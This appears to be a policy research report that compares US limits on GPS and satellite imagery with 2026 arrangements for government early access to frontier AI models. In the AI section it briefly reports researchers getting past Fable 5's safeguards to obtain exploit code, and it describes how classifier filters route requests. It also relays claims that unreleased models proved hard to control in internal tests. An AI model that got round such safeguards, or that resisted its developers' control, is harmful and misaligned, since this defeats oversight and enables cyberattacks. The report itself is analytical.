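American forces can deny civilian GPS in one area by transmitting noise over the middle of the band. Civilian receivers there lose the open code, while an M-code receiver filters out the middle and uses the signal on either side. M-code receivers can also search for their own signal directly, which removes the problem the academies raised in 1995, when most military receivers had to find the open code first.

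The method that persuaded officials to end SA in 2000 can't have relied on M-code, because no satellite was sending it yet. Officials never described what they tested, but it could have worked with the older signals. The encrypted signal had about ten times the bandwidth of the open one, so jamming a narrow band in the middle would have blocked only part of it. The satellites also sent the encrypted code on a second frequency that carried no civilian code, so a jammer could leave that frequency alone. A military receiver that had locked on before it entered the jammed area could probably have kept working.

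Regional denial can affect people far from the fighting. A powerful enough ground transmitter reaches anything above its horizon, which can include an airliner more than 350 kilometres away. Jamming GPS alone may achieve little, because cheap receivers can now use Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. Galileo's main open signal has the same central frequency as GPS, so the same noise blocks both. GLONASS uses other frequencies, which American forces would have to jam separately.

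### How many forces can use M-code?

Very few American forces can use M-code, more than twenty years after the first M-code satellite. Breaking Defense reported that the Army office in charge had fielded nearly 4,000 receivers by the summer of 2026. GAO has estimated that the armed forces could need up to a million, for about 700 weapon systems, so the Army's figure is about 0.4 percent of that upper estimate. It may leave out receivers that other services have bought, but even several times as many would be a small share.

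Breaking Defense and GAO give these dates for different kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | Position in mid-2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Marine Corps ground vehicles | Tests finished, card in production | Army to field 2,000 more receivers by the end of September 2026 |
| Gray Eagle drone | Tests finished in September 2025 | Test office's report |
| Navy destroyers | Contractors still fixing the card | Operational tests from May 2027 |
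| Receiver for the B-2 bomber | In development | First use on one Air Force and one Navy platform in fiscal 2027 |
| F-16 and F-22 fighters | In development | Ready to install in fiscal 2028, first use in fiscal 2029 |
| Handheld receivers | Prototype tested in June 2025 | Available in 2028 |

The Gray Eagle tests did not cover an important function, passing GPS data to guided weapons, because that drone doesn't do it. DOT&E wants another test on an aircraft that does, such as the B-2. The Army doesn't plan to put M-code on any of its other drones. Small drones have too little room and power for the receivers.

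The ground equipment has also fallen behind. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled OCX, a new control system for the satellites that was supposed to be ready in 2016. The program had cost $6.27 billion by January, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system citing insurmountable challenges* (2026). The Space Force will instead upgrade the existing system, which already provides the core M-code functions.

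Civilian GPS is now as accurate as military GPS, and the military's remaining advantage is reliability under attack. But most troops have only part of that advantage. Until they get M-code receivers, they have to use either the older encrypted signal, which is hard to fake but easier to jam than M-code, or the civilian signal.

### How sharp are classified images?

On 30 August 2019, President Trump tweeted a picture of a launch pad in Iran where a rocket had exploded. The picture gave outsiders a rare look at what a modern American spy satellite can see. The analyst Jeffrey Lewis at first thought a drone must have taken it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (2022).

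Amateur researchers worked out which satellite had taken the picture. A circular launch pad looks like an ellipse from an angle, and the shape of the ellipse shows where the camera was. Boise State Public Radio (2019) reported that Marco Langbroek, who tracks satellites, matched this position to USA 224, a classified satellite. The shadows of towers around the pad showed that the picture was taken when USA 224 was passing nearby. Experts widely believe USA 224 is a KH-11, a type of spy satellite that costs billions of dollars.

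Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (2019), reported that the astronomer Cees Bassa estimated that the satellite was about 382 kilometres from the pad and that its mirror was 2.4 metres wide, like the Hubble space telescope's. For green light, the diffraction formula gives a resolution of 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 382,000 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.11 metres (11 centimetres). Press TV also reported that Brian Weeden had worked out the "exact resolution", and that it was better than the 25 centimetres American companies could sell.

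Outsiders couldn't know the resolution exactly because the government hasn't confirmed the width of the mirror. The satellite took the picture at an angle, which stretches the blur along the ground. At 45 degrees, 11 centimetres becomes about 15 in one direction. But the original was probably clearer than the tweet, which showed a photograph of a sheet of paper with glare from a lamp or a flash. USA 224 could also take sharper pictures when it passed closer to its target, and it had been in orbit since 2011, so newer satellites may have better cameras. Roughly 10 to 15 centimetres is a reasonable estimate for that picture, but it doesn't show the best that the government can do.

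Established companies sell images with pixels about 30 centimetres wide. NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026) gives that figure for Vantor's sharpest images, and Airbus's newest satellites match it. If the classified image had pixels 11 centimetres wide, an ordinary car would cover about 670 of them, compared with about 90 in a commercial image.

The gap was probably wider when Ikonos was launched in 1999 with a resolution of 80 centimetres. If the government could already take 11-centimetre pictures then, its lead has fallen from about sevenfold to less than threefold. Robert Cardillo, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2019, told NPR that spy satellite pictures had become less sensitive because so many commercial ones were available. He had joined Planet by then, so he had an interest in saying this, but he had also worked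 with both kinds of image.

One American company, Albedo, has already tried to match the government. It planned to get sharper pictures by flying its satellites low. Albedo has a licence to sell 10-centimetre images, though it needs advance approval for images of sensitive government sites, Payload reported. The licence is in Tier 3, so the Pentagon can also ask for temporary limits.

Albedo's first satellite, launched in March 2025, did not produce a 10-centimetre image. Albedo's *Clarity-1* (2026) explains that the gyroscopes that pointed the satellite wore out because they ran too hot. Engineers could make out cars in some of its pictures, but they lost contact with it after nine months. The company says it proved 98 percent of the technology it needed, and the fault it describes seems fixable. Even so, the government kept its lead in ordinary photographs after the first serious commercial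 attempt to end it.

The 2019 picture doesn't show how good the government's radar satellites are. Umbra has sold 16-centimetre radar images since 2023, but outsiders can't tell how much better the government's classified ones are, if at all.

### Advantages other than sharpness

Companies may photograph a place more often than the government does. Spy satellites that cost billions of dollars each are bound to be few, while Planet covers most of the Earth's land every day. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the spy satellites, buys images from one supplier that covers the whole world daily and from another that can return quickly to the same place, according to GAO's *National Security Space* (2026). But the NRO has been launching a large fleet of smaller satellites since 2024, so its own coverage may be improving quickly.

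The government has a clearer advantage in choosing what satellites photograph. NGA (2026) told Congress that its staff and military partners sit together to weigh image requests and direct many satellites at once. If a commercial image is good enough for one request, they can keep a spy satellite free for a harder one. A newspaper or a foreign company can't order a picture from a spy satellite.

The armed forces can also get commercial products quickly. A military command can order a report based on commercial images and receive it within 72 hours if the need is urgent, or within 24 hours in an emergency. But a change in purchasing procedures in December 2024 threatened to extend the wait to four to six weeks, and officials took a year to fix the problem by approving prices in advance. Paperwork can slow the government more than technology does, since Albedo had processed extracts from its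 images within 30 seconds of receiving them on the ground.

Any customer can buy commercial images and tracking data on satellites, but they can be more useful to people with the clearance to compare them with secret sources. The NGA also receives pictures from drones, spy planes and classified satellites. The Space Force combines commercial observations of satellites with government data to locate the satellites more precisely.

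Secrecy still makes the government's best images hard to share with allies, as Admiral McRaven complained in 2014, so the government shares commercial ones instead. In December 2024 a commercial report helped US Southern Command find possible clandestine airstrips in Ecuador. The United States gave the report to the Ecuadorian government, which could then investigate and disable the airstrips.

### What the military buys

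The NRO's main contract for commercial images is worth $4 billion, can run for up to ten years and covers three suppliers: Vantor, Planet and BlackSky. DigitalGlobe's old ten-year contract was worth $3.5 billion, so the government's purchases were already large before 2014. The main change is that the government now has several suppliers.

Exact budgets are secret, but GAO obtained rounded figures for fiscal years 2021 to 2025:

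| What the NRO bought | Average funding available per year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images under the current main contract | $200–300 million | $438 million |
| Ordinary images under older contracts | $100–200 million | $354 million |
| Radar images | up to $50 million | $119 million |
| Radio signals detected from space | up to $20 million | $55 million |

The Space Force spent another $123.9 million through an online marketplace between January 2023 and September 2025. Much of this went to data on objects in space rather than pictures of the ground. The Space Force also bought analysis that helps locate GPS jammers, and it can share that analysis with allies because the work isn't secret.

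These purchases don't normally stop anyone else from buying the same images, because the government usually pays for a licence to use the data and the company can sell licences to others. Access isn't automatic inside the government either. One official at the Space Force's training command told GAO that the command did not use commercial data from the marketplace, partly because licences cost too much. The official also thought, wrongly in at least some cases, that the command couldn't use data other units had bought.

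The government's satellite images are still sharper than commercial ones, but by less than before, and part of its advantage now comes from access. It can use secret and commercial satellites together, and it has influence over the companies as their customer. One American company told GAO that in March 2026 it had worked with the NRO's commercial office on limits to who could get and publish its images of the Middle East.

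## Is any AI capability reserved for the US government in 2026?

The best-documented arrangements of 2026 give the US government early access to new AI models and a say in who gets them next, but none reserves the strongest model for the government alone. Agencies that do classified work have some models of their own, though it is unclear whether any is more capable than what companies sell. The most powerful models seem to be ones that the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have built but not released. Only the developer can use such a model, unless it gives the government access.

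The government has kept many of the details secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, lists basic questions that were still unanswered in October, including which models the government's review framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

| Arrangement | Who has the stronger capability | Who decides | How long it lasts |
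|---|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | The government, then chosen partners | The developer and the government | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers at first, then approved US organisations | The Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July |
| First release of GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies | White House offices and OpenAI | About two weeks |
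| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Anthropic, perhaps with the government | Open-ended |
| Unreleased models | The developer | The developer | Until release, if that ever comes |

### Early access under the June order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary process for reviewing new AI models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking skills. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it works with officials to choose.

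The 30-day period ends when a company releases a model to its partners, which may be before the public release, so the government's head start over the public can be longer than 30 days. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March and to the public two weeks later, the government could have it from 30 January, 44 days before the public.

Early access creates a temporary capability tier only if officials can use the model for their own work, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. If they can only test it, they just learn what is coming. The order leaves the rules on use to a framework that the government has not published. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework limits which employees can access a model during the review, and requires a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses it. These precautions sound more like testing,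 but they would also suit secret operations.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions, according to Axios. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

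The order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This suggests that the order isn't meant to keep the models for the government.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the preview as exclusive access for the US government. The order puts the government ahead of other partners, but its text doesn't stop a company from showing a model to a foreign government at the same time. In the weeks before the June launch of its model Fable 5, Anthropic had the UK's AI Security Institute test the safeguards alongside the US government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported that the European Commission had also agreed terms with Anthropic for access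 to the related model Mythos. The unpublished framework, which came two months later, may be stricter.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used a compulsory power against Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

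On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It could do this through export controls, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

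Anthropic objected that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company stood to benefit from that result, and the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two sides.

Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were reportedly more than 100 American institutions, including major corporations and government agencies (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable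 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests than before.

For most of those 19 days the government was keeping a capability off the market, not reserving it. In its statements, Anthropic mentions no exception for agencies during the first two weeks. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did have some access that customers lacked, because they tested the new safeguards before Fable came back. From 26 June some agencies could use Mythos 5 while the public had neither model, but so could large companies.

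### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

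OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" these companies' participation with the government, but Axios reported that the government had to approve each customer. The approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

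OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month before the 20 companies saw it, including at meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House. OpenAI didn't describe what officials were able to do with the model, and the previews may have been only demonstrations. If agencies could run the model themselves during that month, they had access about six weeks before the public.

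OpenAI accepted the request as the quickest way to a broad release. It said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

### Who chooses the early users?

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for AI models. But Conner's employer, the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the process is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just watched the government force Anthropic to withdraw two products. This is a convincing explanation of why a company would comply, and OpenAI gave up its planned open launch within days of the request.

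However, a licensing system does not necessarily create a government-only tier, because officials could approve every release and still have nothing better than what approved customers have. In 2026, officials clearly gained power over who else could use a model, and when.

How they use that power is mostly hidden. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite that agreement.

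Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the records it withheld. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director, so it seems companies propose partners and officials approve them.

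The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners ten weeks after they approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Some messages may concern extra users for Mythos 5, and others may concern models the public had not yet heard of.

The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly clears the Republican National Committee before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because the lists are secret and the selection criteria are unpublished. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, but calls for public standards.

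### One model with two sets of safeguards

After the summer, Anthropic continued to offer two versions of its best public model. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

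According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards used smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each conversation for signs of a dangerous cybersecurity task. If the classifiers found any, they blocked Fable from answering and sent the request to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would still not reach anything dangerous.

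If a bank's engineer asks for help finding flaws in the bank's own payment software, Fable 5's classifiers might well treat the request as ambiguous and pass it to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 could do the work itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should summarize a contract equally well. The two versions differ in which requests they will carry out, much as a resolution cap restricted satellite images without changing the camera.

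Access to Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, was vetted but not reserved for the government. In early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, could use it through Anthropic's invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use, and was looking for other suppliers. Some private companies may therefore have had easier access to the model than the armed forces did.

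Anthropic shared the first version of Mythos with a limited group in April, before the order existed. By summer, officials were also involved in choosing users. On the day the export controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners. It is unclear whether officials are also involved in choosing among applicants for Mythos 5.2.

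### Models for classified work

The clearest examples of AI reserved for the government are models that companies adapt for classified work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models available only to agencies that operate in classified environments. Among other changes, these models refuse less often when they handle classified material. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI has also signed a contract with the Defense Department to provide AI on classified systems.

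A model can be exclusive without being more capable in general. Claude Gov was a version of Anthropic's technology for a particular customer, and it refused fewer requests. That is closer to the difference between Mythos and Fable than to a new generation of model. The announcement came ten months before Anthropic first shared Mythos, so it can't show what agencies have now. A secret version of a newer model could exist without appearing in public documents.

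### Models that the companies keep to themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people want future frontier models to stay inside the companies, and others want training to stop.

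Her sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of the capability gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Neither company told Mills that it had decided to keep its best models internal permanently. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

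The public arrangements for government access fit these models badly. The order's 30 days run back from a planned release to partners, so there is no date to count from if a company never plans a release. Anthropic promised on 30 June to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This promise has a similar gap, because the access is for testing "before broad release". A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order does not require developers to ask.

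The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, calls undisclosed models an "important loophole" in national security policy. It points out that newly trained models are more capable than those the public knows about, and that at first only their developers know they exist. Agencies may have private agreements that close this gap. If they don't, the government, like the public, has to wait for the companies to decide to disclose the models.

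## Would the forces that ended the satellite limits also end an AI tier?

If the US government reserved its strongest AI models for itself, foreign competitors would probably match any single model within months. That might not end the tier, because the government could release the old model and reserve the next one. AI companies that wanted to sell their models would have strong reasons to object, as DigitalGlobe did to the satellite image limits. But outsiders would find an unreleased model much harder to get around than Selective Availability. Few writers seem to have compared AI with GPS or satellite images directly, so the parallels below are inferences unless a named source draws them.

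### Foreign substitutes

Foreign companies weakened the American image limits by selling similar pictures to anyone. Open-weight models could weaken a government-only AI tier in the same way, since anyone can download them and the best ones come from Chinese companies that need no American licence. But open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

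In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by counting the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate depends partly on when it is made. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

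Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, the field that worried American officials most in 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models had reached 171 by October, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

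The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for models tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the best open model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the open model got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

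Published benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

Even so, a substitute for one restricted model has already appeared. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's Mythos 5 off the market for two weeks on national security grounds. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anyone could download Kimi from 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. If the government had still been reserving Mythos 5, applying the foreign availability test from its satellite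 rules would have left it little reason to continue.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June, a few months too early, since no such substitute existed yet. The best open model AISI had tested by then matched closed models from the previous November and February, not Mythos.

Foreign substitutes may still do less to end an AI tier than they did to end the image limits, because AI improves much faster. The resolution of the best commercial satellite images improved from 0.8 to 0.31 metres between 1999 and 2014, so a foreign company that reached a given resolution stayed competitive for years. By the time a company matches a leading AI model, the leaders have a better one. If the government reserved each new model for six months and foreign developers were six months behind, the foreign availability test would release each model as soon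 as a foreign equivalent existed, but the government would always be six months ahead.

### How much is a lag of a few months?

The evaluation group METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. A model that is *t* months behind can therefore handle tasks shorter by a factor of

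2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

A three-month lag gives a factor of 2^0.83, or about 1.8. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the table also shows what each lag would mean for a 27-hour task.

| Lag | How many times shorter | Equivalent of a 27-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

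By this measure, someone using the best open model has to break a three-day job into two parts, and with a six-month lag they have to break it into parts of one working day each. That is a real handicap, but much smaller than the nearly fivefold gap in accuracy between military and civilian GPS under SA.

The calculation assumes that the lags Raschka and Epoch AI measured on benchmark indexes also apply to METR's tasks. The doubling time itself seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in several ways, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. An error of that size would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons are less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

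Equal ratios between task lengths are not always equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling in length. The example above uses tasks of several hours, so this problem probably has little effect on it.

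A larger problem is that test tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time and compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratio between a leading model and a trailing one could still hold in real work, but the table is not a forecast of what an agency could do with 27-hour AI.

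### The lag behind unreleased models

All these lags are measured from the date a closed model became public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release, the true lag is six months. On METR's trend, a six-month lag means closed models can complete tasks 3.2 times as long as open models can, compared with 1.8 times for a three-month lag.

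Nobody outside the companies knows how long the hidden part of the lag usually is. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October, so the partners had it nearly two weeks before the public, and Google had it for longer. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models much stronger than their public ones, which suggests a gap of more than a few weeks.

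A government tier would lengthen the hidden lag between building a model and releasing it. At present, a company that holds back a model gives up sales, so it usually releases the model eventually. If the government paid for exclusive use, the model might never be released. Analysts would then see open models catching up with the best public ones but not the models reserved for the government, and could conclude that the tier was disappearing when it was actually growing.

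Outsiders could estimate the resolution of a secret spy satellite from the size of its mirror. No comparable formula lets them calculate the abilities of an AI model they have never used.

### Distillation and other workarounds

Users got around SA with differential correction. The nearest equivalent in AI is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar outputs. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's ability without its developer having to discover the methods behind it.

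Differential correction relied on a signal the military had to broadcast, and distillation relies on answers an AI company has to show its customers. But a reference station removed nearly all of the SA error within seconds, while distillation takes a large training run and gives an imperfect copy. The station also only received the signal, so the military couldn't tell who was measuring the errors. An AI company can see who sends it questions and can block accounts that seem to be collecting answers for training.

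People disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, writes that American companies and security agencies stepped up their accusations in the autumn, while Anthropic strengthened its defences. Chinese developers then released no major models for about two months, which many people saw as proof that they depended on distillation. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, 佘 called it a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot had earlier credited its progress to its own changes to the model's design.

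One release can't settle this, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, and no defence is likely to stop all copying. But the release shows that American companies did not stop Chinese progress by making distillation harder. Distillation alone also can't explain how a follower would overtake the model it copies, as 佘 points out, so it would reduce a tier's lead more easily than end it.

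Outsiders can't distil an unreleased model. This is the biggest technical difference from SA, because the government had to broadcast the degraded signal to everyone but could keep a reserved model on a secure network. Outsiders could still copy the best public model, but their copy would be as far behind the reserved model as the public one was.

Some kinds of training don't need a stronger model. A reference station could correct GPS because surveyors had independently measured its position, and developers have a similar independent check in mathematics and programming. A computer can test whether a proof is valid or a program works, and developers can train a model by rewarding the attempts that succeed. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes recent gains in both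 fields to such training. This training is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm. An AI tier would therefore probably be least effective at restricting coding and hacking, where anyone with enough computing power can check their own progress, and more effective for tasks that depend on judgement.

A user can also make up for a weaker model by running it many times, much as a surveyor could average GPS readings over an hour and a half. Open models are cheap enough for this. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would buy 71 runs of the open model. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 97 percent (1 − 0.95^71).

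Repeated attempts help only when someone can recognise a success and the failures do little harm. A mathematician can discard seventy bad proofs, but a hacker who makes seventy clumsy attempts on a defended network will probably be detected. Repetition also doesn't help if the model cannot complete one of the steps. The Chinese model that cost $1.19 a run completed less of AISI's main simulated attack than an older, second-rank American model did.

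### Commercial demand

Civilian users helped end SA because the better signal already existed and millions of people could use it at no extra cost. Similarly, a company can offer a finished AI model to customers as soon as officials allow it. AI companies also need the revenue, because frontier models are expensive to develop and a company that can't sell its best model will struggle to pay for the next one.

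A delay would cost an AI company more than it cost DigitalGlobe. While DigitalGlobe waited for permission, it could keep its sharp original images and sell some of them later, but an AI model loses value much faster. Stewart (2026) reports in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. A company that waited a year to sell a model might find customers already getting the same results elsewhere for a fraction of the price.

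The government could pay for exclusive use, as it did with Ikonos's images of Afghanistan. It would have to cover the sales the company gave up, which could be enormous for a model with uses in nearly every industry. DigitalGlobe's argument about shared costs applies here too, since the government would have to pay only part of the model's cost if other customers could use it.

Officials could weaken this pressure by giving access to the customers with the most influence. Under SA, the Coast Guard and the airlines had to use the same degraded signal as hikers, so powerful groups wanted SA to end. Developers can choose an AI model's users one by one, and in 2026 about 200 large firms could use Anthropic's Mythos while the public couldn't. If a government tier also let in major banks, software companies and defence contractors, few of those left out would have much power to end it. The limit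 on images of Israel lasted partly because the people who most wanted sharper pictures were archaeologists and campaigners, who had little influence.

In *Locking Down Autonomy* (2026), the writer John Robb argues that the effort to restrict advanced AI has less to do with security than with keeping its benefits for incumbent elites. The list of approved companies fits his view, but it also fits the security explanation, since large software companies are the ones that have to fix the flaws Mythos finds.

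Cheap alternatives could also reduce demand for reserved models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation. A company that only wants to sort invoices has no reason to lobby for access to the most capable system. SemiAnalysis found that the open model DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, with a combined benchmark score of 94.1 against 95.5. Surveyors similarly put up with SA because they could get corrections. An AI tier would mainly hurt customers with the hardest problems, such as drug developers and security researchers.

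Private ownership helps end a government-only tier only if the owners want to sell. Both the satellite companies and their customers wanted sharper images on the market, so the government was the only obstacle. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now fear that their strongest models are unsafe to release. If the companies come to agree, they will not lobby for permission to sell those models, and an AI tier will not face the kind of opponent that was most effective against the image limits.

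### A narrower way to deny misuse

The Pentagon agreed to end SA once it could block GPS in one region without degrading it worldwide. AI companies can be even more selective by refusing a single request, closing one customer's account, or checking conversations for signs of an attack. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* points out that a company which hosts a model can monitor, limit or revoke a customer's access after granting it. If such safeguards work, the government can keep a model's hacking abilities from criminals without withholding its scientific or business abilities.

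Anthropic followed this logic with Fable 5, but officials stopped trusting its safeguards once researchers got past some of them. *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump’s Ban of Anthropic’s New AI Models* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, which is the reasoning behind the foreign availability test. The government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic added a new filter, so an improved safeguard seems to have helped end that restriction, much as regional denial helped end SA.

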